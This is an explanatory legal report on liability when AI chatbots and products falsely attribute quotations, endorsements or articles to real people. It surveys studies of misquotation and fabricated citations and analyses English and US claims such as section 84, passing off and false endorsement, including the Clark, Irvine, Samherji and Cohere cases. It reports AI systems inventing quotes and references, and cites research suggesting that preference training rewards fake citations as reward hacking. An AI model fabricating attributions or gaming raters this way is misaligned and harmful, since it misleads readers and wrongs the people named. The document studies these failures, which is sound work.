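# Liability when AI systems falsely attribute statements or endorsements to real people

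## How AI systems put false words in real people's names, and the legal claims that apply

Misattribution means presenting words, work or approval as a real person's when they are not. People did this long before computers, and the law on it developed around newspapers, book covers and advertisements. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request, has made misattribution easy and often accidental.

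On 29 May 2025 the BBC asked Perplexity, an AI search service, why refuse workers in Birmingham had gone on strike. The answer included a list of "Key Quotes". The BBC could not find one of them, credited to a Birmingham City Council spokesperson, in the BBC article that Perplexity cited or anywhere else it looked. In another, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the association of public broadcasters.

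AI tools can also give advice under an expert's name. Angwin v. Superhuman is a US lawsuit over a writing tool that offered AI editing advice in the names of real writers. Sellers can also use a creator's name to sell work the creator did not make. In August 2023 the American publishing commentator Jane Friedman found about half a dozen books on Amazon under her name that she had not written and that read to her like AI output. She reported that Amazon at first declined to remove them because she had not registered her name as a trademark.

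Responsibility in such cases depends on who did what. The developer builds the model, the deployer puts it into a product or a piece of work, and the user types the prompt. One company can be both developer and deployer, as Google is with its Gemini assistant.

### How a false attribution comes about

Training adjusts a language model's internal numbers so that it predicts likely text, without giving it a stored library of articles to search. When a user asks what a politician said about a strike, the model generates words likely to come from such a speaker on that subject, in the usual form of name, verb and quotation marks. If the real sentence appeared often enough in the training data, the model may reproduce it. If not, the output still looks like a quotation, because the model does not check the words against a record as it generates them.

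Language models seem to store only a weak link between most people and the words they wrote. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models by asking them who wrote each of thousands of quotations. The models had no documents to consult, and step-by-step reasoning was off or at its lowest setting. GPT-5.1 named the right author 26.7% of the time on one of the two datasets, and several models scored under 10%. Accuracy rose with the author's fame. Naming the author of a quotation is the reverse of inventing words for a speaker, and some of the misses were answers that named nobody. The results are therefore better evidence of how little the models know about who wrote what than of how often they fabricate.

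Models guess when they have little to go on partly because of how they are trained. According to OpenAI research cited by the EBU and BBC, common training and testing methods reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tests the more specific suspicion that training on preferences encourages fake citations, because it rewards answers that look supported and a rater who does not check cannot tell an invented citation from a real one. If that account is right, better search alone will not end fabrication. Only the developer can change how a model is trained, but the user's request also matters. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) found that ten models produced no formal citations in 3,030 answers to questions that did not ask for any.

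Most assistants now look things up through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system turns the question into a search, places selected passages in the prompt and has the model write an answer from them, usually with links. Errors can start with the search. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, classified 1,497 wrong answers to questions about the day's news. In 38.8% the system had found nothing adequate, and in another 32.7% it had found a different source on the same subject and answered from that. Some of these answers replaced a particular speaker's claim with what people generally say on the topic. Publishers' restrictions on automated copying may contribute. Every question came from a BBC article, yet three of the six chatbots cited the BBC in 0.2% of their answers or fewer and had to work from secondhand reports,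 which the researchers attributed partly to the BBC's restrictions.

A model can make errors when writing its answer even when the right article is in the prompt. In the EBU and BBC study, ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair". His economy minister had said this, and the article ChatGPT cited named her correctly. ChatGPT also quoted Justin Trudeau as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said "It's a very stupid thing to do", and several news outlets had reported this as a denunciation of a "stupid" trade war, so the false quote probably came from a journalist's paraphrase. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) grades subtler distortions, such as dropping a crucial qualifier from a source's claim or reversing the claim.

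The deployer controls most of this: which sources the search covers, what instructions the model receives, how the product displays links, and whether anything checks the result. Quotations are the easiest part of an answer to check by machine, because a string of characters either occurs in the source or does not. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran this check on 14 models, which had to answer 222 questions from heart and diabetes guidelines and copy out a supporting quotation for every claim. Ignoring formatting and marked omissions, every quotation from Claude Opus 5 passed, compared with 69% from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of Opus 5's claims. Adding further passages from the same guidelines would have raised that to 85.1%, so the main problem was that the model quoted too little. A smaller share of its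 claims went beyond the text it had read.

Sometimes product design puts a real name on AI output. Apple suspended an AI feature that summarised news alerts after it falsely told some iPhone users, under the BBC's logo, that the murder suspect Luigi Mangione had shot himself. *Lawful disruption* (2025), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, describes other false notices under the same logo. The model wrote the bad summary, but Apple's layout presented it as a statement by the BBC. When a deployer puts an expert's name on advice written by a model, the attribution is false even if the advice is excellent, because the expert did not give it.

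When an AI system imitates someone's work, the user usually supplies the name. A model trained on pictures or texts labelled with their makers' names learns to associate each name with a style, so a prompt for a scene in the style of a given illustrator produces something close to that illustrator's work. Developers decide whether to allow such prompts. OpenAI, for example, announced in 2023 that its image generator DALL·E 3 would decline requests for the style of a living artist. A user who gets such a picture can keep it, sell it as their own, or sell it as the illustrator's, and only the last is misattribution in the ordinary sense. *AI, Copyright, and Productivity in the Creative Industries* (Glenster, Hampton and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless treats the prompt itself as a problem. It recommends that the UK government issue guidance on recognition and payment for artists whose names users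 put into prompts, alongside measures against false attribution in outputs.

### How often it happens

The EBU and BBC study is still the one usually cited. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity a common set of 30 questions in 14 languages. Each question included a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Significant sourcing problems were the most common type, appearing in 31% of answers. Many of these came from Gemini, which had them in 72% of its answers, compared with no more than 24% for any other assistant.

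The 45% also includes problems other than misattribution, such as missing context and factual errors. For direct quotations, the journalists checked whether the words matched the cited source and whether the answer named the right speaker. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation, ranging from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. That is about 126 answers, or slightly under one in twenty of all those rated. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in the later round, though the two rounds used somewhat different product versions.

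When the EBU called for enforceable accountability from AI companies in July 2026, it still relied on the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's annual news survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

In the closest thing to a 2026 repeat, which asked a narrower question, Suzgun and colleagues gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories over 14 days in February. The chatbots were right 88.1% of the time, and four of the six scored above 90%. Only 67 of the 12,600 answers, roughly one in 190, attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place. But the format makes the task easier, since a chatbot choosing among five options never has to compose a quotation. On a single day's questions in April,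 accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70% when the researchers removed the options. It fell further, to between 19% and 70%, on questions containing a false detail, the kind people ask about a remark they half-remember. The weakest model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reach many people and can misrepresent the pages they cite. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that nearly one claim in nine had no support in the cited pages. On medical topics, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) extracted 24,060 statements from the summaries and could score only 12,175 of them against a cited source. In one case, the summary told a user to keep a child awake, an instruction that none of the cited pages contained. The summary did not put the instruction in quotation marks, but a reader would reasonably take it as advice from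 the pages' publishers.

Error rates are worst for scholarly references. Naser tested ten models without search, and they produced 69,557 citations. The share that matched no record in three databases ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures somewhat overstate how many references were invented, because a web search found that 8 of 75 supposedly invented ones were real. Invented references often attach a real researcher's name to a nonexistent title, which misattributes work to that person.

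A large part of the spread comes from how much text the model is given. When Berman and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to describe the background of a quotation, without asking for the author, it named the right author 13% of the time. When the supplied documents included the author's name, it did so about 96% of the time. All these tests used models that have newer successors, so error rates for products on sale in late 2026 are probably lower. That may not be true of every product, since Haiku 4.5 invented more references than the version before it in Naser's audit.

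### The legal claims

Neither English nor US law has one general wrong of misattribution. Claimants pick from several older claims, and each protects something different.

**Passing off** is a common-law wrong in England and other Commonwealth countries. It means misrepresenting goods or services as coming from or approved by someone else, in a way that damages that person's goodwill, which is the power of their name or business to attract customers. In Reckitt & Colman v Borden (1990), the House of Lords held that a claimant must prove goodwill, a misrepresentation that deceives customers or is likely to, and damage. The claim also covers false endorsements. In Irvine v Talksport (2002), the racing driver Eddie Irvine won against a radio station that had doctored a photograph so that he seemed to be listening to the station. Passing off protects trade, so someone who does no business under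 their own name will struggle to bring a claim.

**False endorsement** is the closest US equivalent. Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, lets people sue over a use of their name or identity that implies they sponsor or approve a product. They need a commercial interest in their identity but not a registered trademark. They must show a likelihood of confusion, meaning that ordinary consumers would probably mistake who made or approved the product. Courts consider factors such as how well the defendant's customers know the plaintiff and whether anyone was actually misled. A defendant may argue nominative fair use, meaning that it used the name only to refer to the plaintiff, without implying approval. The Act gives authors less help against reverse passing off, which means selling someone else's work as one's own. In Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox (2003), the Supreme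 Court read the "origin" of goods to mean the maker of the physical product, not the author of its content.

**The right against false attribution**, in section 84 of the UK Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, lets anyone, professional writer or not, object to being named as the author of a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work they did not create. The claimant does not have to prove goodwill, lost sales or a deceived buyer. A court still has to decide whether readers would take the statement as naming an author, and whether the words amount to a "work". The second question is a real obstacle where a chatbot has invented a single sentence. US federal law has a similar right only for a narrow class of visual art.

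**The right of publicity** is a matter of state law in the US and lets people control commercial use of their name, likeness or voice. California's statute covers knowing use on products or in advertising, and New York's covers use for advertising or trade. The claim doesn't require anyone to be confused, so an advertiser who prints a singer's photograph beside the words "not endorsed by" has still used her likeness to sell. News reporting and commentary generally fall outside the right because they aren't commercial uses, and free-speech protections narrow it further. England has no equivalent, and Mills & Reeve call English protection against deepfakes "patchwork at best".

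Defamation law protects people against false statements that lower them in the eyes of others. The claimant doesn't need to have a trade, be an author or show that customers were confused, but does need to show harm to their reputation. Sensible editing advice falsely attributed to a writer may cause no such harm. In July 2025 the law firm Mills & Reeve noted that nobody had yet tested a defamation claim over AI-generated content in the UK. The firm thought that people who publish or share such content were more likely defendants than the AI company, though the company could also be one.

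The claims fit Friedman's case better than the Birmingham union leader's. Friedman does business under her own name, and whoever listed the books used that name to sell them, so she has some basis for nearly every claim above, provided she can find the seller. The union leader has much less. Perplexity did not use her supposed approval to sell anything, the altered sentence is hardly a literary work, and it makes her sound milder than she was. These claims cover misquotation in news answers least well, although researchers have measured it more closely than any other kind of misattribution.

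### Surviving a motion to dismiss

Many US rulings on AI and misattribution come from the opening stage of a case, and news reports often describe them as victories. A plaintiff files a complaint that sets out the alleged facts and legal claims. The defendant can then file a motion to dismiss, an early request to end the case. The judge assumes that the specific facts in the complaint are true, without hearing witnesses or weighing evidence, and decides whether the law could plausibly give the plaintiff a remedy on those facts.

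A judge deciding a motion to dismiss must treat the facts alleged in the complaint as true, so denying the motion doesn't establish what happened. If a complaint describes customers who believed that a writer had approved a product, the judge assumes this is true, but the company may later show that no such customers exist. The denial still carries some legal weight because the judge has accepted that the claim can cover that kind of conduct, though other trial courts are free to disagree.

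A judge who grants the motion has decided that the claim fails even if the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. She may hold that the law does not cover the conduct, which also hurts other plaintiffs with similar claims. Or she may find only that the complaint left out a necessary fact, in which case she will often let the plaintiff revise it.

Claims that survive go on to discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. In a misattribution case, this may be the plaintiff's first chance to learn who chose the names and whether anyone tested the output. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute about any important fact. The remaining claims go to trial, where the plaintiff must prove them, and the loser can appeal. Many cases settle, often because discovery is expensive and embarrassing,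 and a settlement leaves the legal question undecided. English courts can also end a claim before trial, by striking it out if it discloses no reasonable grounds or by giving summary judgment against it if it has no real prospect of success.

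## English law on words a person never wrote: Noah v Shuba and Clark v Associated Newspapers

In the 1990s, English courts decided two cases about the kinds of false attribution that AI systems now produce. In Noah v Shuba (1991), the defendant had added words to a text the claimant wrote. In Clark v Associated Newspapers (1998), a newspaper had made up a politician's diary.

Dr Norman Noah was a consultant at the Communicable Disease Surveillance Centre, part of the Public Health Laboratory Service. *A guide to hygienic skin piercing* (Noah, 1983) advised people who did tattooing, acupuncture, ear piercing and hair electrolysis. Shuba reproduced parts of the guide in an article and added words that made Noah seem to recommend a product. In *Noah v Shuba*, which Copyright User's *The Hollywoodland Deal* uses as a teaching example, Mr Justice Mummery held that the guide belonged to Noah rather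 than his employer, because he had not written it as part of his job. He also held that the added words were a false attribution, even though the text around them was Noah's own, and awarded modest damages.

He applied section 43 of the Copyright Act 1956, the forerunner of today's section 84. The decision matters for AI because retrieval systems often mix copied and generated text. A chatbot answer that puts two real sentences and one invented sentence inside the same quotation marks has the same fault as Shuba's article, and the accuracy of the real sentences does not excuse the invented one.

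In Moore v News of the World (1972), the singer Dorothy Squires, former wife of the actor Roger Moore, had given an interview to a journalist, and the paper printed the result as a first-person article under her name. She said the words were not hers. The trial judge left the jury to decide whether readers would think she had written the article, and the Court of Appeal approved. The jury awarded her £4,300 for libel but only £100 for false attribution.

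Alan Clark was a Conservative MP whose published diaries still sold well in 1997. From that March, the London Evening Standard ran a weekly parody of them by the journalist Peter Bradshaw, first as "Alan Clark's Secret Election Diary" and later as "Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary". Clark's photograph appeared beside the heading, and a short introduction underneath gave Bradshaw's name in capitals and explained that he was imagining how Clark might have recorded events. According to O'Hanlon's (1998) summary of the judgment in *Law report*, Mr Justice Lightman found for Clark on both section 84 and passing off. In his view, the paper had "succeeded too well in making the articles look real". Witnesses who had been misled supported Clark, but the judge said he would have reached the same conclusion without them.

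He used a different test for each claim. For passing off, Clark had to show that a substantial number of readers were likely to be misled for more than a moment, even if others got the joke. For section 84, according to the case summary *Alan Kenneth McKenzie Clark v Associated Newspapers Ltd*, the court had to settle the column's single meaning, as in a libel case, and then decide whether the column, read that way, named Clark as its author. If readers were evenly divided over whether a claimant wrote a column, the claimant could therefore win in passing off but lose under section 84.

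Lightman ordered the Standard to stop publishing the column in that form and to pay Clark's costs, and he directed an inquiry into damages. He said the paper could keep printing parodies if it made plain that Bradshaw was the author and did not attribute them to Clark. The order is a useful model for AI products because the judge objected to the layout, not the writing. A deployer that prints a writer's name in large type with "AI-generated" in small type underneath is repeating the layout that lost the Standard its case.

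### Section 84, element by element

The right against false attribution in section 84 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* lasts until 20 years after the person's death. A claimant must prove that there is a work, that it was falsely attributed, and that the defendant did one of the acts listed in the section. Some of those acts count only if the defendant knew or had reason to believe that the attribution was false.

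Elsewhere the Act defines a literary work as any work, other than a dramatic or musical one, that is written, spoken or sung. An invented interview answer can therefore qualify, as can an invented article. The Act does not specify a minimum length, and it is unclear whether the text must be original enough for copyright. The sections on an author's right to credit and right to object to distortion of their work apply only to a "copyright" work. Parliament left that word out of section 84, which is a good reason to think that a false attribution can be unlawful even when nobody owns copyright in the text.

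An attribution is an "express or implied" statement of who the author is, and for most purposes it must be "in or on" the work. A name next to a passage in quotation marks would normally be enough. The section also covers false claims that a text is an adaptation of someone's work, and for literary works adaptation includes translation. If a chatbot writes an English sentence and labels it a translation from a Brazilian novelist's essay, but the essay contains no such sentence, the label falls within the wording.

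The defendant must then have done one of these things:

| Act | Example | Must the defendant know, or have reason to believe, that the attribution is false? |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing copies to the public, or exhibiting an artistic work in public | Printing a newsletter that contains an invented article | No |
| Performing a literary work in public or communicating it to the public | Posting the same article on a website | Yes |
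| Possessing or dealing in copies in the course of a business | Stocking a book that carries a false author's name | Yes |
| Dealing, in business, in an altered artistic work as if the artist had left it that way | Selling a retouched print as the artist's own version | Yes |

A further subsection extends the right to other public material containing the false attribution, such as a poster advertising the book.

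If the fake books listed under Jane Friedman's name were sold in Britain, this rule would make whoever published them liable, even without proof that they knew the attribution was false. A shop that only stocked the books would be liable once it had reason to believe she had not written them, and her complaint would give it that reason. A company that printed copies to order might count as issuing them itself.

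Chatbot answers reach people over the internet, which probably puts them in the second row. In Tom Kabinet (2019), the EU's Court of Justice treated the supply of e-books for download as communication to the public, not as distribution of copies. That ruling was about the right to sell books, not false attribution, but the British Act uses the same two categories throughout. If its reasoning applies here, the chatbot's operator is liable only if it knew or had reason to believe that the attribution was false. A parish newsletter editor who trusts the chatbot and prints its invented text on paper has no such protection. This odd result comes from a distinction that Parliament drew with printers and broadcasters in mind.

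"Reason to believe" is a fairly demanding standard. In LA Gear v Hi-Tec (1992), a copyright case on the same phrase, the court held that the defendant must know facts that would lead a reasonable person to the belief, and that facts that would only raise a suspicion were not enough.

### Passing off without a sale of fake goods

A claimant in passing off must prove goodwill, misrepresentation and damage. Goodwill belongs to a business and is local, so the claimant needs customers in the UK, not just fame there. The defendant can be liable without meaning to deceive and without being in the same trade as the claimant.

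Irvine v Talksport settled that a celebrity can sue for passing off over a false endorsement. The station, then called Talk Radio, had sent about 1,000 advertising buyers a photograph of Irvine, doctored to replace the mobile phone in his hand with a radio marked "Talk Radio". Swan Turton's *Eddie Irvine v Talksport* recounts that a director of Irvine's team rang his manager to congratulate him on the supposed deal. Mr Justice Laddie held in 2002 that the claimant must prove a significant reputation or goodwill, and that a "not insignificant" part of the market would wrongly understand from the defendant's conduct that the claimant had given approval. He awarded £2,000. In 2003 the Court of Appeal raised this to £25,000, the lowest fee Irvine would have accepted for the endorsement.

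In Fenty v Arcadia (2015), the clothing chain Topshop sold a T-shirt carrying a photograph of the singer Rihanna, whose surname is Fenty, with a licence from the photographer but not from her. She won because her earlier dealings with Topshop and the nature of the picture would lead many buyers to think she had approved the shirt. The Court of Appeal made clear that English law has no "image right" that lets a celebrity control the use of her name or picture, so she would have had no case if buyers had not been misled about her approval.

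That limit matters for AI imitations of less famous people. In the slides *Common law*, the lawyer Fairhurst (2025) regards passing off as likely when someone uses a synthetic version of a person to promote a product. He rates protection as low for lesser-known people and for those, such as politicians, who are not known for selling their image.

Shantell Martin, an artist who draws in black and white lines, is less famous than Rihanna, but the deputy judge, David Stone, readily found that she had goodwill in Martin v Bodegas San Huberto (2025). She had sued over an Argentine wine whose label resembled one of her wall drawings. According to NIPC Law's *Copyright and Passing off*, he relied on an event at Tate Modern, a solo show in London, her social media following and paid work for brands including Puma and Absolut. He held the importer liable for passing off the wine as endorsed by her.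 Her claim failed for two redesigned labels, which shared only lines, loops, dots, birds and suns with her drawing. The damages at stake were small. The judge gave the parties a short time to settle, after which, D Young & Co note, the case would go to the small claims track.

Two points in Martin carry over to AI. The message of approval came from the drawing on the bottle, so a deployer may be liable even if its product never states that the person approves. The judge also adopted a textbook statement that liability for putting deceptive goods on the market is strict and that honesty is no defence. A company sued for passing off over a name its model generated therefore cannot defend itself by proving that nobody at the company chose the name.

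The English decision closest to a case about an invented quotation is *Samherji Hf v Oddur Fridriksson*. In 2019 leaked documents linked Samherji, an Icelandic fishing company, to alleged bribery over fishing quotas in Namibia. In 2023 Oddur Fridriksson, an art student who works as Odee, registered samherji.co.uk, built a convincing copy of a corporate website and emailed news outlets a fake press release in which Samherji admitted wrongdoing and promised restitution. The Fishing Daily reported the apology as genuine. Samherji obtained an injunction eight days after it discovered the site, and Teverson (2024) gave it summary judgment for passing off, copyright infringement and malicious falsehood.

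Fridriksson had not sold fish or claimed Samherji's endorsement. Teverson still found passing off, because the website misrepresented itself as Samherji's and the company lost control of its reputation while the site was up. He relied on Burge v Haycock, where the Countryside Alliance, a campaigning body, stopped a man from standing as its candidate in a local election. Brooke (2001) recorded that the trial judge in Burge had thought an earlier decision about a political party bound him to rule against the Alliance. Together the two decisions extend passing off beyond ordinary trade.

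Mann (2025), in *Oddur Fridriksson v Samherji HF*, refused permission to appeal. Fridriksson's counsel argued that the company had no goodwill in Britain because shoppers bought its fish under other names. Mann held that its reputation with retailers, some of whom inspected its plants in Iceland, was enough. On free expression, he upheld Teverson's view that Fridriksson could criticise the company freely, including with the words "We're Sorry" on the wall of a Reykjavik museum, but could not present his own text as the company's official statement. Samherji received £1 in nominal damages and had not asked for more.

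The case does not establish a general rule against falsely attributing words to a company. Fridriksson admitted that the work needed deception, and it deceived people through its combination of domain name, logo and contact addresses. A chatbot that misquotes Samherji in an answer under the chatbot's own brand does not impersonate Samherji's website.

### A quotation invented for a little-known scientist

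Suppose a gardener asks a chatbot whether charcoal improves peaty soil. The answer includes three sentences in quotation marks, credited to a real soil scientist at a British university, saying that charcoal is useless and that the companies selling it know this. She never said or wrote them. No English court has decided a case like this. Getty Images v Stability AI, the best-known English judgment on generative AI, was decided on trade mark and copyright law.

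Three sentences probably make a work. The old test, from Exxon v Exxon Insurance (1982), was whether the words offer information, instruction or literary pleasure, and what failed it was only a single invented word, "Exxon". European copyright law has since accepted that an extract of eleven words can be protected if it shows its author's own creative choices. The operator would reply that a plain statement about soil shows no such choices. Clarke (2025), in *Boghossian v IOP Publishing Limited v Djokic*, a dispute over who wrote a physics paper, set out authorities under which scientific prose may leave little or no room for creative freedom. The operator's reply works only if section 84 requires an original work in the copyright sense, and the absence of the word "copyright" from the section suggests that it does not.

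The operator could also argue that there is no work because no human wrote one. But the Act protects works "generated by a computer" with no human author, although Taylor Wessing find it unclear exactly what that phrase covers. It would be risky for the scientist to rely heavily on this provision, because RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* describes its repeal as likely.

The word "public" is a bigger obstacle, because only one gardener saw the answer. EU decisions that still influence English courts define the public as an indeterminate and fairly large number of potential recipients. The scientist could reasonably reply with ITV v TVCatchup (2013), in which the Court of Justice held that a streaming service communicated programmes to the public even though each viewer had a separate connection. The chatbot is also open to anyone, she would say, and its operator should not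 escape liability by composing a new falsehood for each customer. But every TVCatchup viewer could watch the same programme, whereas the chatbot may never produce those three sentences again. On a single private answer, the operator probably has the stronger argument. The scientist's argument becomes the stronger one if the operator's records show the quotation in hundreds of answers, if the text sits in a search summary that many people see, or if the gardener posts it on a forum. In the last case, however, the gardener communicates it to the public, and he or she probably has no reason to doubt it.

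Even then she must show that the operator had reason to believe the attribution was false. The operator certainly knows that its product sometimes invents quotations. In the EBU and BBC tests, 12% of answers containing a direct quotation had a significant problem with it. She could argue that an operator with such figures, and with cheap software for checking quotations against sources, has sufficient reason. The LA Gear standard favours the operator, because a one-in-eight chance of a problem raises only a suspicion about any particular quotation. Once she complains, the operator knows about those words, and her claim becomes much stronger if the chatbot repeats them to the public.

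In passing off, the claimant need not prove knowledge, but she must prove goodwill. SEQ Legal point out that the claim helps only people who use their name in a trade, profession or business. A scientist who only teaches for a salary would therefore struggle, but one who advises landowners for a fee or writes gardening books has customers. She does not need many, since the court in Stannard v Reay (1967) found that a fish and chip van had built up goodwill within weeks. Samherji also helps her, because the court accepted a reputation confined to the trade. Irvine's requirement of a "significant" reputation would make her claim harder, but only if she pleads it as false endorsement.

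Her main difficulty in passing off is proving misrepresentation. Clark's name was used to make people read the column, and Samherji's logo was used to make people believe the website. The gardener already had the chatbot open and did not choose it because of her. She can argue that her authority makes the answer more persuasive and therefore the product more valuable, and that, as in Burge, she has lost control of her reputation. A judge could accept that, but would then have to explain why every newspaper misquotation is not also passing off, and English courts have shown no wish to go that far. She would also have to show that a substantial number of people were misled or were likely to be, which is again a problem when there is only one user.

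Malicious falsehood, the third claim in Samherji, suits her words better. Mann accepted that falsely implying a statement came from the claimant is enough to count as the falsehood. But she would also have to prove malice, meaning roughly that the defendant knew the statement was false, did not care whether it was true, or had an improper motive. Malice was easy to prove against a hoaxer but would be very hard to prove against a company whose software made a mistake.

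The operator would also point to the line at the foot of the screen saying that the chatbot can make mistakes. Clark counts against that defence in passing off, because the Standard lost even though it had printed Bradshaw's name in capitals. Lightman said, in words reported by The Independent, that it was no defence that readers would not be misled if they were more "careful, perspicacious, wary or prudent". He cited, among other authorities, Norman v Bennett (1974), a criminal case about a car's false mileage reading, where the court said that a disclaimer must be as bold, precise and compelling as the false statement it is meant to cancel. A general warning under every answer does not tell the gardener that the scientist did not say the words in that particular answer.

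The operator has a stronger argument under section 84, because the court gives the words a single meaning. That rule comes from libel, where the House of Lords held in Charleston v News Group (1995) that a reasonable reader reads the whole article, not just the headline and pictures. A court might decide that a reasonable chatbot user treats every answer as provisional. But "she said this, though we may have made a mistake" still attributes the words to her, and the Standard lost under section 84 even though its notice was far more specific. A label beside the quotation saying that the software, not the scientist, had composed it would probably be enough, but an operator that knew enough to add the label would not want to print the quotation at all.

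## Invented articles and images under real publishers' marks: the Cohere and Getty cases

A news publisher is better placed to sue than the soil scientist because it sells articles under its own name, has usually registered that name as a trade mark, and has readers who treat the name as a reason to trust the article. In November 2025, two courts ruled on claims that AI systems had put publishers' marks on material the publishers never made. The High Court in London decided Getty Images v Stability AI after a full trial, while a federal court in New York decided only that the claims in Advance Local Media v. Cohere could continue.

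### What the publishers allege against Cohere

Cohere, a Toronto company, sells language models called Command, mainly to businesses. In February 2025, fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, the Guardian, Forbes and the Toronto Star, sued it in Manhattan, mostly over copyright. Axios' *News publishers sue Cohere for copyright and trademark infringement* (2025) reports that they also accuse Cohere of passing off "substandard" articles written by its AI as the publishers' own.

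Which of the two problems the publishers describe occurs depends on whether retrieval is on. With retrieval on, Command looks up real articles and allegedly copies them. One answer reproduced eight of the ten paragraphs of a New Yorker article with very minor changes. When retrieval is off and a user asks for a particular article, Command often makes one up. Leaving retrieval on would prevent much of the invention but, by the publishers' account, would also lead to more copying.

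Advance Local Media's *Publishers' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a user asking Command for an article from the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, a Texas newspaper. Command replied "Here is the article from the Fort Worth Star-Telegram" and then produced a text full of fictitious details. Another example, which SiliconANGLE (2025) highlighted from the complaint, was a supposed Guardian article about the Hamas attack on the Nova music festival in Israel that seemed to confuse the attack with the 2020 shootings in Nova Scotia, Canada.

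Cohere asked the court to dismiss the trademark claims and parts of the copyright case. On 13 November 2025, McMahon (2025) denied the whole motion in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*. She assumed that the publishers' account was true, as the rules required, so she did not decide whether Command had invented any articles.

### Cohere's arguments and the judge's answers

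The publishers sued under the Lanham Act's section on registered trademarks and under section 43(a). Both require the plaintiff to show that it owns a valid mark, that the defendant used the mark in commerce without consent, and that the use is likely to confuse consumers about who made or sponsored the defendant's goods. Cohere accepted that the marks were valid but disputed the other two elements.

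Cohere first argued that it had not used the marks in commerce, because its customers buy access to the model rather than particular answers, and each answer is unique and seen only by the user. McMahon instead asked whether Cohere had displayed the marks to consumers in connection with a commercial transaction. She held that the publishers had plausibly alleged this, because Cohere offers a free online trial to win paying customers, so a mark in a trial answer helps advertise the product. She also accepted that a convincing fake could keep readers away from the publisher's own site and so cost it subscriptions and advertising.

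The free-trial reasoning does not obviously cover a company that has already paid for Command and runs it on its own servers. The lost-readers reasoning does cover such a company, but the publishers will need evidence that business users would otherwise have read the Star-Telegram. The judge put off deciding the extent of Cohere's use until after discovery.

Cohere also argued that the publishers could not name one real customer who had been confused. The publishers' own investigators had typed the prompts, and Cohere accused the publishers of using its software to "manufacture a case", according to iNFOnews' *Cohere asks U.S. court to toss complaint from media alleging copyright infringement*. McMahon replied that a claim can rest on an investigator's tests at this stage. She had already accepted, on the copyright claims, that outsiders cannot see what users do with Command.

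Courts in New York usually judge the likelihood of confusion by eight factors from Polaroid v. Polarad (1961), including the strength of the mark, evidence of actual confusion and the sophistication of the buyers. McMahon held that the publishers did not have to go through them, because Command allegedly reproduced their marks exactly. She found confusion plausible in any case, because readers cannot easily tell that the article is invented and might well suppose that Cohere had a licensing deal like those several publishers have announced with other AI companies. Cohere cited decisions requiring confusion among an "appreciable number" of consumers, but those courts had ruled after discovery. Cohere can raise the point again once both sides have exchanged evidence.

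Cohere also relied on nominative fair use, the doctrine that lets a second-hand dealer call a genuine Chanel bag a Chanel bag. Cohere said it had used each publisher's name only to identify the article the user wanted. The publishers agreed that some answers would be fair use, such as one telling the user that Command had no access to the Star-Telegram article. But they argued that, on Cohere's logic, anyone could put Chanel's name on any handbag as long as the purpose was to identify the bag, even wrongly.

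McMahon agreed with the comparison. She was "doubtful" that nominative fair use applied but declined to decide before hearing evidence, although a heading in her decision reads as if she had rejected it outright.

Finally, Cohere argued that trademark law should not govern "communicative products", meaning goods that consist of words. The publishers responded by citing Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused special free-speech protection to a company that used another's mark to identify the source of its own goods. McMahon did not discuss that case and instead addressed the argument through an older Supreme Court decision, Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox. How courts interpret Dastar matters to anyone whose name appears on AI-written work.

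### What Dastar left open

Fox had made a television series about the Second World War and let its copyright lapse. Dastar bought tapes of the series, edited them and sold the result as its own videos without crediting Fox. Fox sued under section 43(a), arguing that Dastar had falsely designated the "origin" of the videos. The Supreme Court took "origin" to mean the maker of the physical product. Dastar had made the videos, so its designation was not false.

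The Court worried that Fox's claim would create a "mutant copyright law", allowing Fox to use trademark law to control a work that anyone was now free to copy. It also worried that sellers could face a claim whether or not they named the original creator, since omitting the name could count as failing to give credit and including it could imply that the creator had approved the copy.

McMahon read *Dastar* as barring only certain claims of reverse passing off. Fox complained that Dastar had sold Fox's work as its own, whereas the publishers complain that Cohere supplied its own work as theirs. She found nothing in *Dastar* that bars claims like the publishers', and Cohere had cited no case holding otherwise.

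In *The New Art Forgers*, a draft article of July 2025, Ohio State University law professor Geddes sees a much larger gap. She writes that Dastar left creators unprotected when others attach their names to work they did not make. She adopts another scholar's example of a novel sold under John Grisham's name that he did not write. On this view, the label is lawful under the rule on origin as long as it correctly identifies the maker of the physical book. Geddes argues that the fake Jane Friedman books show that such cases already happen, and she wants Congress to overturn Dastar by defining "origin" to include the author of a copyrighted work.

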